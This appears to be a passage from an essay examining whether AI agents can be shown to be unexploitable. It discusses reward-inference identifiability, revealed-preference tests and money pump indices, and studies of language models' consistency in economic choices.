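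They first compare the lengths of the candidates. If a pair fits, one short instruction, applying *p* to *R*, produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. A few short instructions also turn the policy into a pair for each of the three kinds of agent in the table. For the creature of habit, the planner follows the policy regardless of the reward, and every reward is set to zero. The maximiser combines a reward copied from the policy with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. The self-defeater is the maximiser with a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward. All three pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

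The most serious problem comes from reversing signs. For any planner *p*, there is a planner −*p* that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what *p* would do. If (*p*, *R*) fits the behaviour, so does (−*p*, −*R*), because the two reversals cancel out, and the second pair takes only slightly longer to describe. An agent that does nearly as well as possible by *R* does nearly as badly as possible by −*R*. So even an observer who had somehow ruled out habits and fitted scores would still have two almost equally simple explanations of the behaviour, with opposite implications for how often the agent loses.

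The size of the difference in complexity depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them, but there is no limit to how long that translator can be. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the instructions described above add no more than a small constant. Most ordinary languages qualify, since they can find a maximum with a short loop. A language invented to favour the sensible pair could make it the simplest, but the designer would first have to decide which pair was sensible.

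For the second step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the odd ones, and they support this with qualitative evidence. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every such bias, for every person and situation. In the odd pairs, the shortfall is the same everywhere, either nothing or one point at each step. They also point out that thinkers have tried for thousands of years to separate human aims from human errors, and nobody has found a simple rule for it.

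Critics replied that these arguments show only that the sensible pair is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, so the right comparison is with the shortest program that produces it. That program might work by applying a human planner to a human reward. If so, the odd pairs, which are built from the policy, would contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer, so a search for the simplest explanation would find the sensible pair first. The critics added that the argument would count equally against physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one could always replace these with an empty initial state and a "law" that lists everything that happens. If simplicity can still lead physicists to the true laws, it is unclear why it could not lead us to an agent's true aims.

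The critics are right that the second step is unproven. But even if the sensible pair is the simplest, it is only a few instructions shorter than its reversal. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a theory's starting probability for each extra bit of length, so a ten-bit difference makes the sensible pair about a thousand times as likely as its reversal at the start. In another language the difference could be twenty bits or none, and no observation of the agent could correct for a bad choice of language. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much, because a planner that ignores its reward can run as fast as the policy.

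The comparison with physics also fails in a way that matters for exploitation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's two authors, observes that when two theories of gravity make exactly the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which is more probable, because we can use either. But two accounts of an agent's aims can make exactly the same predictions and still differ on whether the agent has ever got anything it wanted.

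### Learning the planner and the reward together

Later researchers asked which extra assumptions would make the problem solvable. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. If we assume that people make only random errors, we can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late.

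Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, and they favoured simple planners. This excludes some odder explanations but not the reversed pair, since an agent that minimised −*R* in every task would behave exactly like one that maximised *R*. They therefore needed a further assumption, and tried two. One was that the agent is close to optimal. The other was that the observer already knows the agent's rewards in some tasks, and can use those to learn the planner and then infer the remaining rewards. They tested both on simulated agents that moved around a small grid with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network they used to represent the planner was less accurate than an exact calculation, and the loss in accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the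 planner.

An assumption about competence need not be exactly true to be useful. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how far an agent may depart from each standard model before inferences about its rewards go wrong. Rewards are harder to infer for some agents that a money pump could exploit. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes they would rather have the $100 at once. Someone promised the $100 might pay a cent to switch to the $110 and then another cent to switch back, ending up with $99.98. Preferences like these come from discounting the future at a rate that is not constant. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of such agents generally does not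 reveal enough about their rewards to identify the policy that would be best for them.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an agent that is still finding out what it likes. One version assumes that the agent has "no regret", meaning that its average loss per round, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do well by guessing that the agent's latest action is its best one. But for any method of estimating how much the agent values the other actions, there is some no-regret learner for which the error doesn't shrink. If the agent were choosing between fruits, an observer who assumed no regret could learn its favourite but not how it ranked the others.

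### Provoking a mistake

Watching may be less informative than intervening. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who chooses repeatedly between slot machines and wants to win, while an observer sees which machine the user plays but not whether it pays. The user may misperceive the results. If a machine pays with probability μ, and the user sees a win as a win with probability *u* and a loss as a win with probability *v*, then the machine seems to the user to pay with probability

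ν = *u*μ + *v*(1 − μ).

Biechy and colleagues prove that this user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose machines really pay with probability ν, so the observer can only guess which kind of user it is. In the extreme case where *u* = 0 and *v* = 1, the user is a self-defeater because it mistakes every win for a loss and every loss for a win. Given machines that pay 80% and 30% of the time, this user comes to favour the worse one, just as an unbiased user would if the machines paid 20% and 70% of the time.

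An observer can also test for confirmation bias, which makes people discount bad news more heavily the more confident they already are. The observer keeps the user on one machine, forces many losses in a row, and then lets the user choose freely. An unbiased user switches machines. A biased user who started out confident enough stays, having mistaken most of the losses for wins. In that case, the observer can make the chance of confusing the two users as small as desired by forcing enough losses. The test can fail when the bias is fixed. For example, a user who misses some wins but sees every loss correctly will react to forced losses just as an unbiased user does.

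This experiment is close to a direct test of whether someone can be led into a loss. Biechy and colleagues stipulate that the user wants to win, and the result is a discovery only under that assumption, because a user who liked watching a machine fail would also stay.

### Assumptions about aims and assumptions about competence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer cannot get these from observation alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree about who is behaving irrationally.

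Whether we find unexploitability or presuppose it depends on whether we assume the agent's values or its competence. If we assume that an agent values *a* more than *b* and then see it pick *a*, we have found that it did not lose, and we could have found the opposite. If we assume instead that the agent is competent, we can infer from the same choice that it values *a*, but we have taken for granted that it did not lose. Shah and colleagues tried both kinds of assumption. Assuming near-optimality presupposes the answer, while knowing the rewards lets an observer find it.

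Assumptions about an agent's aims can be modest, such as that the fruit trader would rather keep its 3p. They are easier to defend for people, whose wants we broadly share, than for a system nobody has built yet.

### Interpretation by charity

Some philosophers accept that we cannot identify aims without presupposing rationality, but deny that this is a vicious circle. Donald Davidson argued that we can attribute beliefs and desires to someone only if we find them largely consistent and reasonable, a policy known as the principle of charity. He compared the transitivity of preference with the transitivity of length. If one rod seemed longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would doubt that we had measured length at all. Similarly, if someone's choices were cyclical everywhere, we would have no reason to say they had preferences.

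David Lewis, writing in 1974, imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how those facts settle what Karl believes and wants. He answered partly that we should interpret Karl as a rational agent and, as a separate requirement, that we should give him the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his life so far. The first requirement rules out the self-defeater's planner, and the second also rules out fitted scores, since nobody ought to want only to do whatever they happen to do. Daniel Dennett treated attributing beliefs and desires as a way to predict behaviour, which he called the intentional stance. For example, we predict a chess computer's next move by supposing that it wants to win and asking which move would be best. On his view, if those predictions are good enough, that is sufficient for the computer to count as wanting to win.

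On these views the self-defeater is a bad description of an agent that likes *a*, and we can reject it without evidence. This is a respectable answer to the theorem, and it still allows us to find particular mistakes. If a trader counts its change carefully all day and then pays three pence to end up with the apple it started with, the rest of its behaviour gives us reason to call those three pence a loss.

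But charitable interpretation assumes that the agent is mostly unexploitable, so we can use it only to find exceptions. It therefore gives little support to the forecast that AI will avoid exploitation. Anything with aims would already be mostly unexploitable by this standard, whether or not developers and competition had made it more capable. A system too disorderly to interpret would count as having no aims, and therefore as having nothing to lose through exploitation.

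Charitable interpreters also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An interpreter who thinks the violations are reasonable has no charitable reason to explain them away, so charity alone does not guarantee an interpretation that satisfies all four axioms.

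### Reports and inner workings

What someone says is often the simplest evidence of what they want, but speech is behaviour too, and the policy in the theorem already includes the agent's answer to any question. A thorough self-defeater that wanted *b* would say it wanted *a*. To use reports as evidence, we have to assume that the agent knows what it wants and tells the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's accounts of themselves are stable enough to show what they want, since the order of the questions can change the answers.

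Trusting reports still assumes much less than trusting the agent's behaviour in general. Someone can be honest and clear about wanting to save money but be hopeless at it. If we trust such a person's reports, we can find out whether they are exploitable.

The theorem is about behaviour, so it doesn't prevent us from looking inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want Bob to win, so that she can flatter his ego and seduce him, and call because his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, but both would lead her to call.

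Her algorithm could show what she wants. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is *below* one half, she seems to want Bob to win. Once we know what she wants, we can judge whether she played well by her own score. If she wants Bob to win, calling was probably a mistake, since her hand is almost certainly the better one.

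In this case we would find that Alice is exploitable, but that conclusion depends on what the parts of her algorithm mean. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a variable labelled as Alice's chance of winning might represent something else. If the number calculated from Bob's manner were really *his* chance of winning, calling when it was below one half would be a sensible way to make money, and the same code would belong to an Alice who wanted the money. We would probably treat the number as an estimate of whatever it tracks best, which assumes that this component works reasonably well but leaves open whether Alice as a whole does.

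## Can money or another outside score break the circle?

Economists test shoppers for exploitability without first finding out what they want. They use money as the score, comparing what each basket of goods cost with what other baskets would have cost at the same prices. They do not need to know whether a shopper prefers apples to bananas, but they still have to assume that the shopper would rather have more than less, has stable tastes, and cares only about the goods being compared.

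### Revealed preference

Suppose apples cost £1 and bananas £2 in one week, and the prices swap the next week. A buyer with £5 a week buys one apple and two bananas in the first week, and two apples and one banana in the second.

| Basket | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 apple, 2 bananas | £5 (bought) | £4 |
| 2 apples, 1 banana | £4 | £5 (bought) |

Each week the buyer passed over the other basket, although it cost £1 less. Economists say that such a purchase reveals a preference for the basket the buyer took. In the first week, the buyer could even have had the cheaper basket with a third apple added, and in the second week the cheaper basket with a third banana. If we write (1, 2) for one apple and two bananas, and *U* is a utility function that represents the buyer's tastes and rises with every extra piece of fruit, then

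*U*(1, 2) ≥ *U*(3, 1) > *U*(2, 1) ≥ *U*(1, 3) > *U*(1, 2).

No function can satisfy this, because *U*(1, 2) would have to be greater than itself. The fruit trader's preferences led to a similar contradiction, but this time we need only the receipts and the assumption that more fruit is better, instead of a list of preferences.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles like this of any length. Basket *x* is revealed preferred to basket *y* if a chain of baskets leads from *x* to *y* and the buyer took each one when the next cost no more. GARP requires that if *x* is revealed preferred to *y*, the buyer never took *y* when *x* was strictly cheaper.

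Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that an economist with only a finite list of purchases needs no other test. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states the theorem as three equivalent conditions. Here *x*ₜ is the basket the buyer chose at prices *p*ₜ, and *p*·*x* is the cost of basket *x* at prices *p*.

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers *u*ₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that *u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*.
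- There is a continuous, concave utility function, rising with the quantity of goods, by which every purchase was the best the buyer could afford.

We can read *u*ₜ as the utility of basket *t* and λₜ as the value of an extra pound when the buyer bought it. For the buyer above, the second condition requires *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

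A buyer who took three apples and one banana in the first week, and one apple and three bananas in the second, would pass. Each basket would have cost £7 in the other week, so neither purchase reveals a preference between them. Setting both *u*s to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities. These numbers give a utility function whose value for *a* apples and *b* bananas is the smaller of *a* + 2*b* − 5 and 2*a* + *b* − 5. In each week, no basket the buyer could afford scores higher than the one the buyer took.

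If the shop sells only whole fruit, *a* × *b* also fits the same two purchases. It gives 0 for four apples and 1 for one apple and one banana, so it ranks the mixed pair higher. The earlier function gives −1 and −2, so it ranks the four apples higher. An economist can therefore establish that some utility function fits the purchases without knowing which one is the buyer's, and the strict knowledge claim fails here too.

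### The money pump index

If the two sets of prices kept alternating, an arbitrageur could buy each basket in a week when it cost £4, store it, and sell it to the buyer for £5 the following week. Over two weeks the arbitrageur would gain £2 from a buyer who spent £10. The buyer could have avoided this loss by storing fruit too.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, divide the gain by the spending to get the money pump index, which here is 2/10 = 0.2. For a cycle of *n* purchases, the index is

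MPI = Σ *p*ₖ·(*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₊₁) / Σ *p*ₖ·*x*ₖ

where *k* runs from 1 to *n* and the basket after the last is the first one again. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, describes the arbitrageur's profit as a charge for upgrades. The first purchase implies that the buyer would pay at least £1 to swap (2, 1) for (1, 2), and the second that the buyer would pay at least £1 to swap back. This is almost the same as the two-fruit pump that Harris used.

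Many researchers use a different measure, Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). They shrink every budget by the same proportion, just enough to remove the violations, and the CCEI is the fraction of each budget that remains. It is 1 for a buyer who satisfies GARP. For the buyer in the example it is 0.8, because a basket costing £4 no longer costs less than the budget once the budget falls from £5 to £4.

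Both measures are in money, but they can lead to opposite conclusions. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases in which two of the comparisons are between baskets that cost exactly the same. The slightest cut in the budgets breaks the cycle, so the CCEI is 1. But in the third comparison the buyer spent 1 when the alternative cost only 0.01, which makes the money pump index about 0.83. With other prices, the index can be arbitrarily close to 1. So someone who chooses money as the score must still decide whether to count the whole loss or only the smallest budget adjustment that would break the cycle.

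### What the shopper must be like

Without the assumption that more is better, no purchases can fail the test, because a utility function that gives every basket the same number makes every purchase a best one. With that function, the two strict steps in the fruit buyer's chain of inequalities become equalities and the contradiction disappears. Afriat's theorem needs only a weak form of the assumption, called local non-satiation, which says that the buyer always strictly prefers some other basket very close to the one in hand. This guarantees that the buyer has a use for the last pound. It is still a claim about what the buyer wants, and it comes from outside the choices. Sen argued that any test of consistency needs something from outside the choices.

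Tastes must also stay the same. Someone who wanted bananas in the first week and apples in the second could have made the same purchases as the fruit buyer and got what they wanted both times. More generally, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) notes that utility may depend on a factor the experimenter can't see, such as a reference point against which the buyer judges gains and losses. The choices will still satisfy GARP if that factor is fixed, but may not if it varies.

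Finally, the test assumes that only the listed goods matter to the buyer. Suppose a host wants to impress his guests by serving as much of the more expensive fruit as possible. With £5, he can buy two pieces of it at £2 each and one piece of the cheaper kind at £1. He therefore buys (1, 2) in the first week and (2, 1) in the second, and fails the test. But he has served four pieces of expensive fruit. The £4 baskets would have given him only two, and the £2 he saved would have bought only one more. An arbitrageur could make £2 from the host without making him worse off by his own standards. For him, a £2 banana and a £1 banana are different outcomes, much as staying at home was two outcomes for Maurice. If utility can depend on prices in any way, then every set of prices is a new menu, and no pattern of purchases can violate the axiom.

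Measuring the loss in money also assumes that a pound is worth the same to the buyer each time. Suppose someone buys four apples at £3 each in a good week, and one apple at £1, with their last pound, in a bad week. They satisfy GARP, because they couldn't have afforded four apples in the bad week. Yet an arbitrageur who bought four apples at £1 each and sold them at £3 each would gain £8. Buying the single apple at £3 and selling it at £1 would lose £2, leaving a profit of £6. The buyer has made no mistake if money was scarcer in the bad week. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) studies an arbitrageur who can exploit patterns like this one as well as breaches of GARP. It connects the arbitrageur's long-run gain to the buyer's wasted utility when utility is quasilinear, meaning that an extra pound always adds the same amount of utility.

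These assumptions are mostly reasonable for groceries. They are much weaker than assuming a list of what the shopper likes, and one can often check them separately, for example by asking whether the shopper was on a diet in one of the weeks.

### Supermarket records

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a city in the American Midwest. The stores' checkout scanners recorded the purchases from June 1991 to June 1993, and 396 of the households violated GARP at some point. Most of the violations were small. The index was centred around 6%, or about $12.80 for a household that spent the average of $213 a month on food. Poorer, older and less educated households tended to have more severe violations.

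With 26 observations per household, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ potential cycles, too many to check one by one. Echenique and colleagues used short cycles. Kader estimated the average over cycles of every length by sampling and got very similar results for the 396 households.

Some of the violations may be errors in the data, because shoppers don't always pay the shelf price, for instance when they get a discount. Echenique and colleagues tested whether such errors could explain the losses, and could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. But the test assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household at each purchase, and it is prone to miss real violations. The result therefore shows that the evidence against the households is weak, but not that they were unexploitable.

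Nobody collected the $12.80. Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrageur a fictional character and take no position on whether real arbitrageurs drive inconsistent consumers out of the market. To collect the money, someone would have had to know a household's habits, store its groceries and sell them back at the right moment, for a few dollars a month. The Avoidance premise depends on competition to eliminate exploitable systems, but competition can do this only when exploiting them is worth the effort.

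### A paid experiment, and what passing is worth

Choi and colleagues ran a more controlled test with 1,182 adults from a panel representative of the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices, dividing points between two accounts at different rates of exchange. At the end, a computer picked one of the 25 choices and one of the two accounts at random, and paid the person €0.25 for each point in that account. Younger, more educated and higher-income people were more consistent. Among those mainly responsible for their household's finances, being one standard deviation more consistent was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after the researchers adjusted for income, education and other characteristics.

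This association suggests that the test detects something useful outside the laboratory. But Choi and colleagues point out that GARP makes no assumption about what is reasonable to maximise. Suppose someone always puts everything into the left-hand account, even when the same budget would buy 50 points there or 100 points in the right-hand one. Both accounts are equally likely to pay, so this person accepts a 50% chance of €12.50 when they could have a 50% chance of €25. Their choices still satisfy GARP, because they maximise a utility function that counts only points on the left. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will avoid losses in euros, the score the experimenters paid by.

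Passing also means little if someone choosing at random would probably pass. The fruit buyer had three ways to spend exactly £5 on whole fruit each week, which makes nine possible pairs of purchases, and only one of those pairs violates GARP. A buyer choosing at random would therefore pass eight times out of nine. Over ten weeks of alternating prices, this buyer would pass about one time in four, and over twenty weeks about 3% of the time. Economists call a test's ability to catch such buyers its power. Power is low when incomes change much more than prices, because a shopper who is simply richer in one month than another has few chances to contradict earlier choices.

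More choices make the test harder to pass. In a data set of 154 people who each faced 50 budgets, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) found in *GARP-EFM* that only 20 satisfied GARP, although the average CCEI was 0.870. So most of these people fail an exact test of whether they maximise some utility function, though many come fairly close to passing.

### Language models as shoppers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the same kind of test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They told it to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. The test had four versions, each run 100 times, in which the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for another person, or meat and tomatoes. They also tested 347 Americans. Of the random choosers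 they simulated, 99.9% violated GARP, so the test had plenty of power. The table gives the average CCEI.

| Choice | People, standard wording | GPT, standard wording | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

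GPT was more consistent than people under the standard wording, which gave each price as the number of units that one point would buy. When the researchers instead gave the number of points that one unit would cost, GPT's scores fell sharply, even though the budgets were the same. Its scores also fell when it had to pick from eleven options on the budget line rather than name any position on it. People also became less consistent after these changes, but the drop was smaller.

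Under the new wording, the model's 25 answers conflicted with one another, so the change did more than give it different preferences. In the sharing task, it tended to allocate slightly more to whichever person's money was more expensive, like the host with his expensive fruit. Chen and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar tasks GPT may fall back on patterns common in its training text, such as splitting things equally.

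Even GPT's good scores are hard to interpret as evidence of preferences. Chen and colleagues estimated the weight it put on one of the two goods in each task. The weights were 0.508 for the better outcome of a gamble, 0.504 for money today, 0.512 for money for itself and 0.501 for meat. The corresponding weights for people ranged from 0.513 to 0.735. GPT treated itself and a stranger in much the same way as meat and tomatoes, so it may have been applying one numerical rule whatever the goods were called. Such a rule can satisfy GARP perfectly. A one-line program that always spent half its budget on each good would get a CCEI of 1, because that split maximises the product of the two quantities.

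The newer tests cover more models and measure the effects of irrelevant features of the prompt in more detail. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied twelve models available in June 2026, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Each model had to choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter, without reasoning first. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk.

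Every model scored a perfect 1 on monotonicity, which here meant favouring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1 for four of the models. The models did much worse when the researchers changed things that shouldn't matter. When offered two identical portfolios, several models nearly always chose the same letter. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both of the others changed the models' odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Scores for independence from this third option ranged from 0.920 for the smaller Llama model to 0.122 for Gemma 4. A score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

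Such a change need not reverse a choice, since a model whose odds of preferring one portfolio fall from 1,000:1 to about 65:1 will still nearly always choose it. Buchanan and Foster also observe that choosing by position costs nothing when the two portfolios are identical. But they removed the effect of position from the monotonicity and transitivity scores by first averaging each model's answers over both orders of presentation. A counterparty who could choose the order would face the unaveraged answers, and might be able to sell the slightly worse of two almost equally good portfolios by listing it in the favoured position. The high transitivity scores do not rule this out.

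Wording can also change what a model will pay. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses models' choices between hotels to infer how much extra they would pay for particular features. The amounts differed between models, rose or fell with information about the user, and were highly sensitive to positive descriptions of a feature. Information about the user may be a good reason to pay a different price, since a business traveller may not care about the view, but a more flattering description of the same view isn't a good reason. If an agent would pay £20 for a view when the description was flattering and give it up for £10 when the description was plain, a dealer who controlled the descriptions could make £10 each time they sold the view and bought it back.

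Whether this counts as exploitation depends again on the outcome descriptions. Andrews proposes asking the same question in several wordings and treating inconsistencies between the answers as violations. But he would test a model's consistency only within a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model playing two roles should give the same answers in both. This is sensible, but it means the tester has already decided that a change of role can justify a change of choice and a change of wording can't.

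Andrews also reviews work by Tak and colleagues (2026), who found that violations of the expected utility axioms were widespread but became much less common when models reasoned more before answering. So models allowed to reason may not share the weaknesses that Buchanan and Foster found. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, cautions that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain, and does not treat them as evidence of a stable utility function.

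### What a model has to lose

Participants in the Dutch experiment could lose real money by choosing badly. GPT-3.5-Turbo had nothing at stake, because nobody delivered the meat or the tomatoes it chose. Inconsistency counts as a loss only on the assumption that more is better, which doesn't obviously apply to imaginary points.

The model may have been imitating a person who wanted points. If so, its inconsistent answers might mean that it imitated the person badly, or that it correctly predicted the person's inconsistency. Neither explanation would show that the model had lost anything as measured by a score of its own.

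The stakes are higher when a model spends someone else's money. Buchanan and Foster focus on the principal, the person the model chooses for. If the model's choices form a cycle, a counterparty can take the principal's wealth. Money is a reasonable score here because the principal cares about it, and we can usually ask the principal what else matters.

Consistency isn't enough to protect the principal either. Buchanan and Foster estimate how averse each model is to risk by fitting the formula

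*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is a portfolio's expected return, σ is its standard deviation, both in percent, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio offers a return of 10 with a standard deviation of 30, and another offers 5 with a standard deviation of 10. A model prefers the riskier one if its β is below about 0.0057. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, with a β of 0.003, would take the riskier portfolio, while Ministral 3, with a β of 0.011, would take the safer one. A perfectly consistent model could make either choice, and we can't call either a mistake without knowing how much risk the principal wants to take.

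Tests like these can therefore show that a model is a safe agent for a given owner in a given market. Developers have good reasons to want that, which gives some support to Avoidance measured by the owner's score, but not to Avoidance measured by the AI's own score.

### Physical resources as the score

Some defenders of the argument from unexploitability look for a score that would suit any capable system, whatever it wanted. The usual candidates are physical resources such as energy, matter, time and computing power. Nearly every aim needs some of these, so an agent that gives them away is usually less likely to get what it wants. An observer using this score has to assume only that the agent has some aim that resources would help it achieve.

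Competition gives a second reason, which doesn't depend on a system's aims. Systems that are easy to drain tend to lose their resources to others, so a system that still controls a great deal of energy or computing power after a long period of competition is likely to be hard to drain. This would be true of bacteria and trading firms as well as AI systems.

The score shows a clear loss only when an agent loses some of one resource and gains none of another. An agent that spends energy to save time may have made a good bargain or a bad one, depending on how much energy an hour is worth to it. Even a pure loss of resources need not matter to the agent. Suppose a machine's only aim is to keep a lamp lit for a year. This takes 10 kilowatt-hours, and the machine has 500. If a trader takes it through a cycle of swaps that leaves it with 3 kilowatt-hours less each time, an observer who scores by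 energy will record a loss on every round. By the machine's own score, the first 163 rounds do no harm, because they leave it with 11 kilowatt-hours. The next round would leave it with 8, which is less than the lamp needs.

Many advanced systems may well want all the energy they can get, but that is an assumption about their aims, and a stronger one than assuming they have some use for energy. Other agents might want to hold fewer resources. A factory, for example, may pay to have its waste heat removed, even though a neighbour with a greenhouse would gladly take it.

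An agent that nobody can drain may still have preferences that fit no utility function. The lamp machine might prefer red light to green, green to blue and blue to red, but refuse to spend any energy on changing the colour. No trader could drain its battery by offering it new colours, and an observer who scored it by energy would find nothing wrong, even though its preferences over the colours would be circular.

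## Can an agent be unexploitable whatever the score?

An observer who doesn't know the agent's score can check whether the agent loses by every score it might have. For example, an observer who knows only that the fruit trader values a change of fruit at less than a penny can be sure that the trader lost on its three paid swaps, because they are a loss by every score that fits this description.

Showing that an agent has *not* lost is harder. An agent that took three apples and five pears, when it could have had five apples and three pears, did badly by a score that favours apples. To do as well as possible by every score that counts fruit as good, it would need both the most apples and the most pears, which is rarely possible. People who reason about a whole class of scores therefore require only that no available alternative is better by every score in the class.

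### Moving money between wards

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend. Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, values all lives equally and doesn't care about money for its own sake. If $1 million saves one life in one ward but would save three in another, he can save two more lives by moving it. Once no such move is left, we can name a price, such as $500,000 per life, for which he funded the options that cost less per life and rejected those that cost more.

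Robert need not have any price in mind. He might refuse on principle to put a price on life, and rearrange the budget until he can't save any more lives. His choices may also fit several prices. If he accepts every option below $500,000 a life and rejects every option above $600,000, with none in between, his choices fit both $510,000 and $590,000. The result applies only to options that are small compared with the budget. Robert couldn't afford a $200 million programme that saved 100,000 people, even though it would cost only $2,000 a life.

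So far the only score has been the number of lives saved. Suppose instead that Robert values ten-year-olds and seventy-year-olds differently, and we don't know by how much. He moves some money so that two more children and eight fewer old people survive. Elsewhere he makes two decisions that each save two more old people and one fewer child. The first decision makes sense only if a child is worth at least four old people, and the other two only if a child is worth at most two. Together, the three decisions save the same number of children and four fewer old people, which is worse by every score that counts an old person's survival as good.

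The class of scores still has to exclude some scores. Yudkowsky's other example is Alice, who starts with eight apples and an orange, makes three trades, and ends with five apples and an orange. A reader who commented on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* pointed out that all her trades are sensible if fruit is a nuisance. If each apple is worth −2 to her and each orange −7, the value of her holdings rises from −23 to −21, then −18, then −17. To say she was exploited, we have to assume that more fruit is better, as with the economists' shoppers.

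We also have to decide how many goods there are. In Yudkowsky's story, the $1 million pays for a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny. If we count each patient's survival as a separate good, moving the money to save three other people is no longer an improvement in every good, because Johnny dies. Robert's budget is then undominated. The argument that he wasted money depends on treating lives as interchangeable, which Yudkowsky stipulates.

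### Supporting weights

The price per life is a case of a general result. Write each option as a list of amounts, **x** = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), one for each good. An option is undominated if no alternative has at least as much of every good and more of at least one. If the agent can also choose any mixture of the available options, then for every undominated option **x** there are weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, none negative and not all zero, such that

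*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ ≥ *w*₁*y*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ

for every available option **y**. With two goods, we can see why by drawing the options on a graph. Anything better than **x** would lie above it, to its right, or both, and nothing available does. Because mixtures are allowed, the available options form a shape without dents, so we can draw a straight line through **x** with all of them on one side. The slope of the line gives the rate at which the agent seems to trade one good for the other.

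The result can fail without mixtures. Suppose a hospital director has three options: (10, 0), which saves ten patients in the first ward and none in the second, (0, 10) and (4, 4). The last option is undominated because each alternative saves fewer people in one of the wards. But no weighting of the wards gives it the highest score. If a life in the first ward has weight *w* and a life in the second has weight 1 − *w*, the options score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4, and the larger of the first two is always at least 5. If the director can also choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10) by tossing a fair coin, doing so saves (5, 5) on average, which dominates (4, 4).

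A director who wants some survivors in both wards could reasonably disagree. If the score is the number of survivors in the worse-off ward, (4, 4) scores 4 and the coin toss is certain to score 0. Saying that (5, 5) beats (4, 4) assumes that a gamble is worth its average in each ward. That assumption would be harmless if the choice came up every month and only the yearly totals mattered, since the director could alternate. For a single choice, it takes for granted much of what expected utility theory was meant to explain.

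### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald proved a similar result for choice under uncertainty, with states of the world in place of goods. Yudkowsky calls it the real argument for expected utility but admits he cannot reduce it to a simple demonstration.

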